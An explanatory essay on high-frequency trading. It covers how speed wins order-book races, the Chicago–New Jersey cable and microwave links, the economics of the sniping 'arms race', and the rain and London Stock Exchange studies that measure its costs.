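# High-frequency trading: what machine speed earned and how long it lasted

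## What high-frequency traders do and what their speed consists of

High-frequency trading is the buying and selling of shares, futures contracts and other financial instruments by computer programs that respond to market events in millionths of a second, or billionths in the fastest cases. The firms trade their own money, make very large numbers of small trades, and mostly hold what they buy only briefly. Most are young, specialised and quite small, and big banks play little part. *Material Signals* (MacKenzie 2018) puts their share at around half of all trading in American shares and futures, and about a tenth of trading in foreign exchange for near-immediate delivery. These figures are rough because public data do not show which kind of firm placed each order. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, interviewed 194 people in the markets for that article, including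 54 high-frequency traders. His book *Trading at the speed of light* gives a longer history of the change from face-to-face dealing on trading floors to dealing between computers.

The firms' two main trades, market making and arbitrage between related prices, are much older than computers, but the firms made them faster. It is an open question how far speed gives a firm durable power, meaning a lasting ability to keep its profits, shut out rivals or shape the rules. The answer depends first on how being a few microseconds (millionths of a second) faster earns a firm money on an exchange.

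### What it is worth to arrive first

Stock and futures exchanges mostly match orders through a limit order book, an electronic list of standing bids to buy and offers to sell. A program called the matching engine keeps the list and fills the best-priced orders first and, among orders at the same price, the earliest first. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, calls this price-time priority. The gap between the highest bid and the lowest offer is the bid-ask spread.

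MacKenzie reproduces a real order book for shares in Astoria Financial on Nasdaq at about noon on 21 October 2011, with bids at $7.74 and offers at $7.75. In an invented example based on that book, 200 shares are on offer at $7.75, the next offer is at $7.80, and news makes the share worth $7.79. Firms A and B each send an order to buy 200 shares at $7.75. A's order reaches the exchange 100 microseconds after noon, and B's arrives 3 microseconds later. The matching engine gives A all 200 shares, which are worth $8 more than A paid. B gets nothing, and its order joins the book as a bid that nobody may ever accept.

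A lead of three microseconds decided the race, and a lead of three nanoseconds (billionths of a second) would have too. A firm therefore profits in such a race from relative speed, its rank among its rivals, and its reaction time matters only through that rank. Relative speed also matters for patient traders, whose orders wait in a queue. If A and B had each posted a bid for 200 shares at $7.74, with A's arriving first, and a pension fund had then sold 200 shares at that price, A would have bought them all.

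### Two trades older than computers

Market makers continuously offer both to buy and to sell, and earn the difference. A firm that buys Astoria at $7.74 and sells it at $7.75 makes a cent a share, and most share exchanges add a small rebate for the firm whose standing order trades. The danger is being left with a stale quote, a standing offer whose price no longer reflects the latest public information. In the example above, the seller at $7.75 was a market maker who failed to cancel in time. One specialist in market making told MacKenzie that his firm's need for speed was "almost without exception defensive in nature".

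Arbitrage between related prices is possible because the same thing, or nearly the same thing, trades in more than one place. In its pure form, the trader buys where the price is low and sells where it is high. The most important pair in American markets is a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, which trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, and SPY, a fund that tracks the same index and trades in New Jersey. A futures trade ties up far less money than buying the same value of shares, so news about the whole market usually moves the futures first. When the future jumps by four price steps, programs that specialise in accepting other traders' offers buy any SPY shares still on sale at the old price, while market makers' programs race to withdraw their offers. A buyer who does not also sell the future is, strictly, predicting that SPY will follow, though the prediction is very safe.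 Economists call the profit from trading against out-of-date quotes latency arbitrage, and some regard it as a tax on all other traders.

People did all this by hand. On the New York Stock Exchange each share had a designated trader, the specialist, who kept its order book, matched buyers with sellers, and traded for himself when there was no match. The books were private to the specialists and, according to the Cato Institute's *Trading, from Open-Outcry to Microwave Wireless*, a review of MacKenzie's book, were handwritten on pre-printed forms until the 1980s. A specialist could also set his terminal so that no electronic order went through until he pressed "enter". He profited from being able to delay other people's orders and see what they could not, and at the end of the 1990s specialists' operating margins could exceed 50 percent. On Nasdaq, the other large American share market, the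 official market makers typically kept the spread at 25 cents, twice the minimum price step, through an informal norm that they enforced with abusive telephone calls.

Humans also traded against stale quotes. *A Material Political Economy* (MacKenzie, 2016) describes how, after the 1987 crash, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, pressed for a rule requiring Nasdaq's market makers to fill small orders at the prices on their screens. A market maker who looked away for a moment could now lose money to anyone paying closer attention. By the mid-1990s, more than 2,000 semi-professional traders, whom the market makers called bandits, were making a living this way from crowded rooms in lower Manhattan. Speed had also always mattered in the "pits", the trading floors of the futures exchanges. When two traders there bid the same price at the same moment, the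 one whom others saw or heard first got the trade, according to an account by John Lockwood of Algo-Logic Systems in *Engineered Simultaneity* (Borrill, 2026), a paper on the physics of exchange prices.

At least one firm automated its trading by copying human traders. Automated Trading Desk, which the finance professor David Whitcomb co-founded in South Carolina in 1989, sent its staff to sit beside the bandits, watch them and ask why they traded as they did. The staff learned, for example, to sell at once when a leading dealer such as Goldman Sachs lowered its bid, because other dealers would follow. They wrote that reasoning into a program. It beat the people it imitated because the firm's competitors were pointing and clicking, even though its computers were several states away from Nasdaq's in Connecticut.

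### Where the time goes

Latency is the delay between an event in a market and a trader's response reaching the exchange. It consists of the time taken to receive the data, decide, enter the order, and cover the distance between markets. Firms use different equipment to shorten each part.

A trading firm's speed depends first on how quickly it receives market data. An exchange publishes every change to its book as a separate message, and each firm's computers use the messages to maintain a copy of the book. A firm can buy this direct data feed or rely on the consolidated feed, which has to collect and merge the best prices from all American exchanges before sending them out. In a sample from 2015 and 2016, studied by Bartlett and McCrary and cited by Borrill, the consolidated feed took more than fifty times as long, though it has since become faster. Even so, the two sources agreed on the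 best price 97 percent of the time, and the gains from the disagreements came to $14.4 million on $3.7 trillion of trading, or about 0.04 of a basis point (a basis point is one hundredth of one percent).

Firms that traded in Chicago themselves got a better head start. When a firm's futures order traded, the Chicago exchange often sent the firm a confirmation before the trade appeared in the public feed. In 2013 the lead was still one to two milliseconds (thousandths of a second), long enough to act on the share market in New Jersey. A trader who hinted at the trick to MacKenzie in 2011 refused to explain it because he feared losing his job.

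For the decision itself, programmers long relied on C++, a language that lets them work close to the hardware. Since around 2010, even that has been too slow on an ordinary computer in many markets, and firms have put their algorithms directly into the circuits of programmable chips. In December 2011 one of MacKenzie's interviewees thought a reaction time of five microseconds adequate; by October 2016 he said simple signals required less than one. Conversable Economist's *The Physicality of Technology* (2024) quotes an address in which MacKenzie uses 2023 data from the European futures exchange Eurex to infer a best response time of eight nanoseconds, about the time light takes to travel 2.4 metres. An interviewee's benchmark and an exchange's data are different kinds of evidence, but that could not explain so large a gap.

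Colocation, the renting of space for one's computers inside an exchange's data centre, matters most for order entry. It brings the exchange's data sooner and puts the firm's orders within metres of the matching engine. To keep competition inside the building fair, exchanges coil the cables so that every customer's connection is the same length. They also timestamp each order to the nanosecond as it enters their network, because the switches inside can put orders out of sequence. Even with equal cables, a firm could buy a faster connection for around $20,000 a month, with either more capacity or fewer switches on the way.

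Renting space in one exchange's data centre doesn't shorten the distance to other exchanges. American share exchanges run almost all their matching engines in northern New Jersey, in clusters up to 56 kilometres apart, and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange runs its in Aurora, Illinois, 1,180 kilometres away. Light in glass fibre travels at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, while radio signals travel through air at nearly the full speed, so the fastest firms switched from cable to radio between Illinois and New Jersey.

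| Delay | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora to New Jersey, light in glass fibre | 5.9 milliseconds | Borrill |
| Aurora to New Jersey, light in a vacuum | 3.9 milliseconds | Borrill |
| Consolidated data feed, 2015–2016 | 1.1 milliseconds | Borrill |
| New York Stock Exchange's data centre to Nasdaq's, light in a vacuum | 186 microseconds | Borrill |
| Standard connection against the fastest, inside one exchange | 3 microseconds | MacKenzie |
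| Fastest response to a data packet, Eurex, 2023 | 8 nanoseconds | Conversable Economist |

A signal from Aurora takes roughly half a million times as long to arrive as the fastest chip takes to respond. Firms still pay for the chip because those with equally fast links have the same travel delay, so the race between them depends on the remaining delays. A firm using fibre runs about two milliseconds behind a rival whose signals travel at nearly the speed of light, and no chip can make up that difference.

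### How machines replaced the floor

For much of the 1990s, people who traded on screens still typed their own orders. Programs took over in many markets only from around 2000, according to *High-Frequency Trading and the Material Political Economy of Finance* (MacKenzie, 2022). The first venue that suited them well was Island, which opened in 1995 to serve the day traders known as SOES bandits. It executed share trades in under 10 milliseconds, gave anyone a direct feed of its whole order book, and was early in offering colocation. Programs at Automated Trading Desk and a few similar firms posted better prices there than Nasdaq's dealers did, and trading moved to Island. A veteran of Automated Trading Desk recalled that the New York Stock Exchange's attitude had once been "don't even come here", but that a few years later its managers were begging for the firm's business. Nasdaq bought Island,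 and the New York Stock Exchange bought another of the new venues.

A cut in the minimum price step ended human market making. The step for American shares had been an eighth of a dollar, then a sixteenth from 1997. Under pressure from Congress, and against fierce resistance on Wall Street, the SEC ordered prices in cents, and exchanges completed the change by April 2001. Whitcomb, who had campaigned for it, expected spreads to settle at 2.5 or 3 cents. For most heavily traded shares, they fell almost at once to one cent, too little for a human market maker to earn a living.

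By about 2007, programs of all kinds accounted for perhaps a third of American trading volume, up from near zero a decade earlier. That estimate includes both high-frequency trading and the programs pension funds used to split up their large orders. By the late 2000s, according to Aldridge, high-frequency trading firms had taken over market making on most venues. Goldman Sachs paid $6.5 billion in 2000 for Spear, Leeds & Kellogg, a leading firm of specialists, and in 2014 sold its New York Stock Exchange business to a Dutch high-frequency trading firm for $30 million. The first price was more than 200 times the second, though the two deals may not cover quite the same thing, since Goldman bought a firm and sold a line of business.

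Most of the fall in trading costs came early, and the largest single step came from a rule. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2008), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, followed 943 New York shares from 2001 to 2005 and found that spreads kept falling, with interruptions, then flattened as more shares reached the one-cent minimum spread. By the time five-microsecond reactions became standard, around 2011, much of the possible fall in trading costs for the busiest shares had already happened.

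Spreads and automation moved together, but that alone is weak evidence that machines caused the change in spreads. Until 2003, clerks on the New York floor typed in each new best price by hand and barely kept up. The exchange then began to publish these prices automatically, starting with six shares on 29 January and reaching the last ones on 27 May. Automatic publication helped programs far more than people. Because it reached shares on different dates, the three economists could estimate the effect of automation by comparing shares that already had it with shares that did not.

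Electronic message traffic in the largest shares rose by about half. Their quoted half-spread, which is half the bid-ask spread as a fraction of the share price, narrowed by 0.5 basis points, against an average of 5.3. The economists found no reliable effect for small companies, possibly because most of those shares made the switch together at the end, which left little to compare. The results are good evidence that one improvement in the data that programs received reduced the cost of trading large shares by about a tenth, a much smaller drop than the one that came with prices in cents.

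### A gain for machines and a gain for one firm

The same study found that earnings per trade rose for the suppliers of standing orders. This surprised Hendershott and colleagues, who had expected algorithms to narrow spreads by competing with one another, which would have cut those earnings. Suppliers were losing much less to better-informed traders, probably because programs could cancel and replace a stale quote that a person would have left in place, and the suppliers kept some of the saving. Hendershott and colleagues suggested that few good algorithms were yet competing, since a new one takes money and time to build. If so, human rivals did not threaten the suppliers' earnings, which would shrink as more machines arrived.

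Automated Trading Desk, which had at most a handful of automated competitors in 1995, went from large profits to a loss as more arrived. In the first quarter of 2001 it traded about 55 million shares a day at an average profit of almost 0.9 cents each, or close to half a million dollars a day. That profit per share was roughly twenty times what MacKenzie's interviewees regarded as healthy by 2016. In 2003 the firm lost $16 million. One-cent spreads had cut its income, and newer firms from Chicago and Kansas City were entering the share market with systems that were probably faster.

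The firm set up a taskforce on latency and sped its systems up considerably, partly by removing risk controls. Then a programmer swapped a plus sign for a minus sign, and the firm lost $3 million in 52 seconds. It survived by switching to filling ordinary investors' orders on behalf of their brokers, a business where speed mattered less because a program had hundreds of milliseconds to respond. Citigroup bought the firm for $680 million in 2007, and according to a former employee it did so to get that slower business.

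Its computers were faster in 2004 than in 1999, but that did not protect its trading profits, because its rivals had become even faster. Computers had permanently outcompeted floor traders, but the firms using them kept competing with one another for the profits.

### From speed to power

For speed to end in durable power, a sequence of things has to happen:

speed → more trades won → higher trading revenue → revenue that lasts → capital and influence

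Any of the steps from speed to profit, and from profit to capital or influence, can fail. A faster firm may win races to trade against quotes that offer little profit. It may win valuable races but spend the gains on its fast connection. Trading revenue means gains before pay, technology and other costs, so a firm can report a lot of revenue and keep little. Rivals can buy the same chips and links, which reduces the firm's revenue even if it is as fast as before. Even lasting profits may not turn into trading capital, which lets a firm hold positions that others cannot, or into influence over how markets work.

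Whitcomb helped to win the change to prices in cents, which was one of the reasons his own firm nearly failed. MacKenzie attributes whatever influence Whitcomb had more to his standing as an academic economist than to his firm.

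## The race to connect Chicago and New York

According to Shkilko and Sokolov's *Every cloud has a silver lining* (2016), the first fibre-optic cable between Chicago and New York dates from the mid-1980s. It followed existing railway lines and went south through Pittsburgh, which made it about 300 miles longer than a straight line. In August 2010 Spread Networks, a private telecommunications company, opened another cable that crossed the Appalachian Mountains with far fewer detours. Press reports put its cost at about $300 million, excluding the equipment that sends light down the fibres. The round-trip time between the two markets fell from 16 milliseconds to 13.

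News of a jump in the S&P 500 future travels one way, from Chicago to the SPY quotes in New Jersey, so a firm on the new cable got it about 1.5 milliseconds before a firm on the old one. This lead was 500 times the one that decided the race for Astoria shares in MacKenzie's example.

Laughlin, Aguirre and Grundfest (2013), in *Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York*, traced a fifth of all SPY trading between April 2010 and August 2012 to price changes in the main S&P 500 future. They examined 558 trading days and identified each millisecond in which the future's traded price changed. On a typical day, it rose in about 10,000 milliseconds. They then counted the shares that joined or left the best-priced SPY orders on Nasdaq in the 30 milliseconds before and after each change. On one ordinary day in early 2012, about 400 SPY shares left the offers and about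 400 joined the bids during the seventh millisecond after a rise in the future.

### Towers beat the cable

Spread's customers had the fastest route for only a few months. The first microwave network between the two markets was running by the end of 2010, and from about March 2011 SPY's reaction time in Laughlin and colleagues' data began to fall by about another two milliseconds. AT&T had already linked New York and Chicago with a chain of 34 microwave hops in 1949. A new network cost roughly $8 million, less than a thirtieth of the cost of the cable. Microwave carries much less data than fibre, but this trade needs very little. Laughlin and colleagues put the useful information at about one bit per second, similar to Edison's stock ticker.

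The low price attracted many builders. By 2012 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the American airwaves, had licensed at least 15 such networks on the corridor, and about 20 groups were building or running one. Most of the networks used more towers and less direct routes than they needed to. Laughlin and colleagues estimated that spending another $5 million or so would bring the better ones within 0.1 milliseconds of the limit set by the speed of light. Networks did get about that close. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), by the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim, gives a round trip of 8.1 milliseconds, or about 4.05 each way.

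| Fastest link | Period | One-way time (milliseconds) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older fibre | to August 2010 | 7.25–7.95 | Laughlin and colleagues |
| Spread Networks' fibre | from August 2010 | 6.65 | Laughlin and colleagues |
| Microwave, networks licensed in 2011 and 2012 | 2011–2012 | 4.2–5.2 | Laughlin and colleagues |
| Microwave, best | 2015 | 4.05 | Budish, Cramton and Shim |
| Light in a vacuum | – | 3.93 | Laughlin and colleagues |

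Some SPY orders in Laughlin and colleagues' data changed less than 3.93 milliseconds after the futures price moved, sooner than light could have carried the news. The researchers suggest that programs had begun to predict the next futures price move, or that some firms sent orders to both markets at the same instant, timed by satellite clocks. Either way, a firm could still try to get ahead once its link was as fast as physics allowed.

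The owners of the cable did badly. Zayo, a larger fibre company, bought Spread Networks for $127 million in a deal that closed in February 2018, about 42 percent of the $300 million the cable reportedly cost to build. By the end of 2017 Spread was earning about $7.5 million a year before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, on revenue of $22.8 million, according to Fierce Network's *Zayo gets New York-to-Chicago low-latency route with $127M Spread Networks deal*. At that rate, earning back the construction cost would take 40 years. The early years were probably better, since Spread quickly drew "top dollar" from finance before microwave made it somewhat less attractive, according to Telecom Ramblings' *Spread Networks Gets Bought Out By Zayo* (2017). The cable still had more than 60 customers, but they used less than a quarter of its 432 fibres, according to Converge Digest's *Zayo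 to acquire Spread Networks*. Traders still had a use for fibre because it has far more capacity than microwave and works in the rain.

### What the racers were competing for

Budish, Cramton and Shim measured how much traders could earn from price gaps between the S&P 500 future and SPY, using millisecond data from 2005 to 2011. The two prices are almost perfectly correlated over an hour but barely correlated over a few milliseconds. The economists counted an arbitrage opportunity whenever the prices moved far enough apart for a trader to buy one instrument, sell the other and cover the cost of trading. They recorded how long each opportunity lasted and what it would have paid.

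As trading got faster, the time the median opportunity lasted fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the median profit stayed close to 0.08 index points, or $4 on a futures contract worth $50 a point. The number of opportunities rose and fell with the market's volatility, and the total profit available averaged about $75 million a year.

Arbitrageurs competed to be first, and the winner received the same amount as before. This is surprising because ordinary competition would have led them to undercut one another until each opportunity paid almost nothing.

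The $75 million a year is an estimate of the profit available before any spending on cables, towers or staff. It works out to about $300,000 a trading day, which is small next to the market. Trading in the future alone often exceeded $200 billion a day, and $300,000 is 0.015 of a basis point of that. But the estimate covers only one pair of instruments, and many other pairs offer the same trade.

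### Why competition did not remove the profit

The three economists built a model to explain the pattern. It has one security, whose value follows a public signal that everybody sees at the same instant, much as SPY follows the future. Investors arrive at random, and each wants to buy or sell one share immediately. There are also N trading firms, all equally fast, with no private information and no reason to own the security for its own sake. The exchange handles messages one at a time in order of arrival, and in random order when several arrive together.

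One firm acts as market maker and posts a bid and an offer on either side of the share's value, earning half the spread from each investor who trades. When the signal jumps by more than half the spread, one of the market maker's quotes becomes stale, and it sends a message to cancel that quote. The other N−1 firms, whom the economists call snipers, each send an order to trade against it. All N messages reach the exchange together, and the exchange processes the market maker's first only one time in N. A sniper therefore trades against the stale quote with probability (N−1)/N, which is 90 percent with ten firms and 99 percent with a hundred. The market maker loses this often even though it is as fast as the snipers and makes no errors, because its one message has to be processed before all of theirs.

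The spread has to pay for those losses. Let I be the number of investors who arrive each minute and s the spread. Let G be what stale quotes would lose each minute if the market maker never cancelled in time, which depends on how often the price jumps and how far it jumps past the quote. The two roles then earn:

market maker: I × s/2 − G × (N−1)/N

each sniper: G/N

Any firm can take either role, so in equilibrium both must pay the same. Setting the two lines equal gives the condition for the spread:

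I × s/2 = G

The total investors pay in spreads equals the total market makers can lose on stale quotes. The formula depends on neither the number of firms nor their speed. Competition among market makers cannot push the spread lower, because a firm that accepted less would earn more by sniping other firms' stale quotes.

Now suppose that being fast costs each firm c a minute. New firms enter as long as G/N is more than c, and stop when the two are equal. This is the entry condition:

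N × c = G = I × s/2

Total spending on speed equals the total prize, and investors pay for all of it.

Suppose, for example, that the share's value jumps by 5 cents once a minute and four investors arrive each minute. A spread of 2 cents satisfies the first condition, because the four investors pay 1 cent each and each jump offers a profit of 5 − 1 = 4 cents. With ten firms, the market maker takes in 4 cents a minute and loses 3.6 of them to snipers, so it makes 0.4 cents, as does each of the nine snipers. If speed costs 0.4 cents a minute, all ten firms break even. If the cost of speed falls to 0.2 cents, the number of firms rises to twenty. In both cases the industry spends 4 cents a minute on speed, and the spread stays at 2 cents.

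Economists call income of this kind a rent, meaning a payment above what is needed to get the service supplied. Investors in the model need somebody to quote prices, but quoting costs nothing. They pay 4 cents a minute because the exchange handles messages one at a time, which makes being first valuable. As a remedy, the same economists propose batch auctions, which execute all the orders from a short interval together at one price.

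### The prisoner's dilemma

All ten firms in the example would be better off if they agreed not to buy speed. They would still be equally fast, and each would keep the 0.4 cents a minute it earns. But a firm that broke the agreement would win every race. At the existing spread, it could earn the whole 4 cents a minute, either by sniping every stale quote or by acting as market maker and always canceling in time. After paying 0.4 cents for its equipment, it would have 3.6 cents instead of 0.4. Every firm has the same incentive, so they all buy the equipment and break even. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice for itself leaves everyone worse off than cooperation would.

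The same dilemma arises with every new technology. Firms on the old cable had to rent space on Spread's cable, and within a year firms on Spread's cable had to find a microwave link. Each round moved money from traders to engineers and landowners, and in the model it did not change the firms' ranking.

### How far the model fits

The data on the S&P 500 pair fit the model's main prediction, that greater speed changes how long an opportunity lasts but not the profit from it. The evidence on spending gives the model only loose support. Laughlin and colleagues estimated that the cable, the microwave networks and five years of operations would cost more than $500 million. At $75 million a year, the prize over five years comes to $375 million, which is of the same order. The full prize was larger, because the same links also served traders in other pairs. However, the $75 million estimate covers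 2005 to 2011, and most of the microwave spending came later.

The model assumes that firms have equal speeds and can enter freely, and neither was true on this route in 2011 and 2012. Only a small group of firms had microwave links, partly because the FCC limited the number of licences to avoid congested airwaves. In the model, firms enter until nobody makes a profit, but when later firms cannot enter, those already there can keep part of the prize. The model may therefore overstate how much of the prize firms spent on equipment and understate how much a few of them kept.

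Another objection is that the model leaves out a benefit of speed. All the information in the model is public, and snipers contribute nothing by acting on it. In real markets, traders who react quickly to news help prices absorb it sooner. *When Finance Meets Physics (2014)* accepts this, while also describing an arms race among vendors of ever more expensive links. The benefit is real but hard to value at this scale, because it is hard to think of a decision outside trading that would change if SPY caught up with the futures contract two milliseconds earlier.

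Market makers also buy speed to protect themselves, as one of MacKenzie's interviewees did. Brogaard, Hagströmer, Nordén and Riordan, cited by Shkilko and Sokolov, found that the buyers of faster colocation in the Swedish market were mainly suppliers of standing orders, and that trading conditions improved as a result. The model allows for this, since a firm in it gains as much from avoiding sniping as from sniping. But if real market makers are usually faster than the firms trying to snipe them, sniping would be rarer than the model implies.

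The model also leaves out the minimum price step. Its spread can take any value, while the spread of a heavily traded fund such as SPY is usually stuck at the one-cent minimum. There, losses to snipers cannot widen the spread until they are large enough to add a whole cent. Market makers would instead offer fewer shares at each price, so looking only at the spread would miss much of the cost of sniping in the busiest funds.

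### When it rained

Rain and snow block microwaves, which gave Shkilko and Sokolov a way to test the effects of a speed advantage. In 2011 and 2012, only a few firms had microwave links. When heavy rain or snow fell between Chicago and New Jersey, those firms switched automatically to fibre and had about the same speed as everyone else until the weather cleared.

The two economists added up precipitation readings taken every 15 minutes at 83 weather stations along the route. They counted precipitation as heavy when the total was at least one standard deviation above its average, which was true of 10.5 percent of the intervals. Episodes of heavy precipitation lasted 49 minutes on average. They then compared trading in the 100 most active exchange-traded funds (funds like SPY that trade as shares) in wet and dry intervals, controlling for the market's expected volatility. Half of the funds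 tracked American share indexes. The published version, *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining* (Shkilko and Sokolov 2020), reports that, as they expected, the New Jersey market reacted to Chicago futures two milliseconds later when it rained or snowed, which is the difference in transmission time between microwave and fibre.

Trading costs fell by up to 5.2 percent when it rained. Buying and then selling a share in the sample cost about 1.9 cents on average, so the saving was at most around a tenth of a cent. Shkilko and Sokolov's main measure, price impact, fell by up to 6.7 percent. Price impact is how far the price moves in a trader's favour in the seconds after a trade, and therefore how much the other side loses to a better-informed trader. In slides also titled *Every cloud has a silver lining*, Shkilko and Sokolov (2017) report that the number of trades fell by 17.8 percent, though only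 in the funds with the tightest spreads, and that volatility fell by 5.8 percent. One would expect fewer trades and lower costs if some of the lost trades had been sniping.

The design is strong because nobody chooses when it rains, and the same funds switched between the two conditions hundreds of times. Bad weather might also make traders gloomy and slower to react, so the economists repeated the test using only hours when it rained in Ohio but the east and west of the route stayed dry. All the networks cross Ohio, and few financial firms are based there. The results held, and they also held for afternoons alone, which ruled out morning fog as the explanation. Precipitation over Colorado, Utah and Wyoming, far from the route, had no effect. Bad weather also did not change trading costs in the Chicago futures market, which fits a trade in which news flows east and the losses fall on traders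 quoting prices in New Jersey.

When it rained, the spread narrowed in funds where it was wider than one cent. In funds where the spread was already one cent, the minimum price step kept it from narrowing, and more shares were on offer at the best price instead.

The advantage ended for good in early 2013, when Quincy Data, the data-selling arm of the microwave company McKay Brothers, began selling the latest Chicago prices in New Jersey, and New Jersey prices in Chicago, to any subscriber. Other providers followed within months. The economists compared September to November 2012 with February to April 2013 and found that price impact, trading costs and volatility had fallen, as they had when it rained, but this time trading volume rose. After the change, rain had no measurable effect on trading costs, which is a good sign that the earlier effect had come from the links. Comparing the two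 periods gives weaker evidence than the rain does, because there was only one change and no unaffected funds to compare against, and other things may have differed between autumn and spring.

Bill Harts of the Modern Markets Initiative, an advocacy group for electronic trading, used the same results to defend the industry. In *Raining Parade*, he pointed out that trading conditions worsened when a few firms had microwave links and recovered once the links were widely available. In his view, the problem was restricted access, and the market fixed it. The evidence supports him on the recovery, but it also confirms that for about two years a small group profited from being faster than everyone else, at other traders' expense.

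Trading costs fell when microwave access opened up, which is a problem for Budish, Cramton and Shim's model. In the model, the spread is the same whether all firms are equally fast or only the snipers are, so wider access should have made no difference to investors. Shkilko and Sokolov suggest that some traders held back their offers while rivals were faster and returned once that lead was gone. The model doesn't include such traders. But most of the cost it describes could remain even if all firms had equal access. Price impact made up 30 to 40 percent of trading costs in the sample, and removing the microwave lead eliminated only about a fifteenth of that impact. The rest includes losses to traders with any kind of better information, so the rain test cannot show how much comes from races between equally fast firms.

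### Who owns the fastest links

Capacity Media's *Latency Special* reported at the time that Bob Meade, who had studied theoretical physics at Harvard and traded for the hedge fund Ronin Capital, was building McKay Brothers' network to beat Spread's cable by several milliseconds. By 2014 McKay owned the fastest link between Aurora and New Jersey, and rivals were unlikely to beat it easily, according to MacKenzie's *Be grateful for drizzle* in the London Review of Books. Microwave dishes can interfere with one another, so a rival needs the FCC's permission for each new tower or dish, and other firms had already rented the space on the towers closest to the straight line.

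A place on the right towers can last longer than a lead in chips or software, but it did not keep McKay far ahead. In *Global Perspective on Low Latency* (2018), McKay's Stéphane Tyc forecast that the three best networks would be within one microsecond of each other by the end of 2019. He also stated that all the active licences on the route had been filled since 2018. Two high-frequency trading firms, Jump Trading and Virtu, jointly own a rival network, New Line. *A Bird's Eye View of the World's Fastest Networks* (Bhattacherjee, Aqeel and colleagues, 2020), which reconstructed the licensed networks on the corridor, notes that differences of less than a microsecond matter to traders. Both sources are too old to show who leads in 2026.

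Subscribing to a fast network costs far less than owning one. Shkilko and Sokolov describe the subscription to Quincy's price data as a "nominal fee" and give no figure. Spread's cable revenue of $22.8 million from more than 60 customers averages less than $380,000 a year each, although some may have paid much more than others. McKay made its money by selling its speed advantage to many firms. In theory, selling to only a few could earn more, since traders will pay more for news that few others have. Shkilko and Sokolov report that McKay expected a larger customer base to be more profitable, provided that it stayed the fastest. They could not tell whether this had worked, because competitors' copies of the service may have driven down its price.

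By 2016 some American traders were moving from microwave to laser links, which cost more but keep working in bad weather. McKay's maps by then also covered other routes, including one from Washington to Chicago, and exchanges in Europe and Asia. Near the Chicago end of the original route, a newcomer competing on distance would need a licence and tower space that an established network already held.

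## Speed races on the London Stock Exchange, measured

The rain test did not show how much traders lose in races between firms of about equal speed. Public market data cannot show it either, because an exchange's feed reports only the messages that change the order book. Most firms racing for a stale quote send an immediate-or-cancel order, which the exchange cancels if it cannot fill it at once. If firm B in the Astoria example had sent one, the feed would have shown A's purchase but not B's failed order. The feed also omits a market maker's attempt to cancel a quote that has already been taken. An outsider therefore cannot tell how many rivals A beat, if any.

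The exchange does have a record, because it answers every message, including the ones that fail. It tells a late buyer that the order has expired, and a late market maker that the quote has already gone. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill believe their paper, *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2021), was the first to study a full set of these messages. Eric Budish helped develop the model of sniping. Peter O'Neill worked at the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British market regulator, which used its legal powers to get the data from the London Stock Exchange.

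### Recognising a race

The data cover the shares of the FTSE 350, the 350 largest companies on the British market, for 43 trading days between 17 August and 16 October 2015. They contain 2.2 billion messages, or about 150,000 per share per day. A single clock recorded the time each message reached the outer edge of the exchange's network. That is the natural place to time a race, because a firm's equipment cannot speed up a message after that point.

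The economists counted a race when at least two participants sent messages about the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the book. At least one had to try to trade against the quote, at least one had to succeed and at least one had to fail. The messages also had to arrive at the "same time", which needs a definition because no two messages arrive at exactly the same time.

The economists tested whether the later sender could have been reacting to the earlier one. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to process a message and report the result, and the fastest firms needed at least 29 microseconds to respond to a report. Two messages less than about 180 microseconds apart were therefore usually responses to some earlier event. The economists calculated this window separately for each race from the actual processing time, with a cap of 500 microseconds. It averaged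 about 200.

Races were far more frequent than coincidence would explain. If messages had arrived at random, at their average rate, a typical FTSE 100 share (one of the hundred largest) would have had one or two pairs of messages a day within 200 microseconds of each other. It had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The next 250 largest shares averaged 70 races a day each.

The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, though the median lead was 46 microseconds and the average was 79. In about 4 percent of races, the message that reached the exchange first lost, because the computers that check incoming messages vary slightly in how long they take. All the races in one FTSE 100 share took up about 0.04 seconds a day, but they accounted for about 22 percent of the trading in these shares by value.

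### Who won, and who paid

Six firms won 82 percent of the races in FTSE 100 shares and lost about 85 percent. The busiest firm won 21 percent and lost 18 percent, and the next won 18 percent and lost 27 percent. Slower firms were rarely in contention, and none of the six won consistently. Nine weeks of data are too few to show whether the same firms stay ahead for years.

Aquilina and colleagues split the six according to whether they mostly traded against other firms' quotes or also supplied quotes of their own.

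| Group | Share of races won | Share of race volume taken by hitting quotes | Share of race volume supplied by standing quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four mostly aggressive firms | 54% | 57% | 11% |
| Two firms doing both | 28% | 22% | 31% |
| Everyone else | 18% | 21% | 58% |

About a third of all race volume came from the four aggressive firms trading against somebody outside the top six. The winning message was an attempt to trade in 90 percent of races and a cancellation in the rest.

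Most of the quotes hit in races belonged to firms outside the top six, which weakens the objection that real market makers are usually too fast to be sniped. These firms tried to cancel in under 8 percent of the races that involved their quotes, against 35 percent for the top six. Speed also gave imperfect protection, since the top six lost an average of 1.7 basis points on quotes that racers hit, compared with 1.9 for everyone else.

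Slow market makers can still survive. In the earlier example, a slow market maker would earn 4 cents a minute from investors, lose all of it on stale quotes, and break even because it spent nothing on speed. Aquilina and colleagues prove that fast and slow market makers can supply quotes at the same spread.

### What the races were worth

To value a race, the economists compared the trade price with the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer ten seconds later. The average FTSE 100 race was worth £1.95, or about half the minimum price step. The median race was worth nothing, and the top tenth were worth £8 or more each. Across all the shares, 29 percent of races lost money by this measure. Losses cannot happen in the simple model, where public news gives the share's exact value, but the racers acted on signals that were usually, not always, right.

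The average prize also depends on the ten-second horizon. Measured ten milliseconds after the race, it was £1.14. The winner starts with a small loss because it buys at the offer price before the midpoint has moved, and it profits only as other quotes catch up.

The yearly sum for the FTSE 100, at £2 a race, is:

537 races × £2 × 100 shares × 250 days = about £27 million

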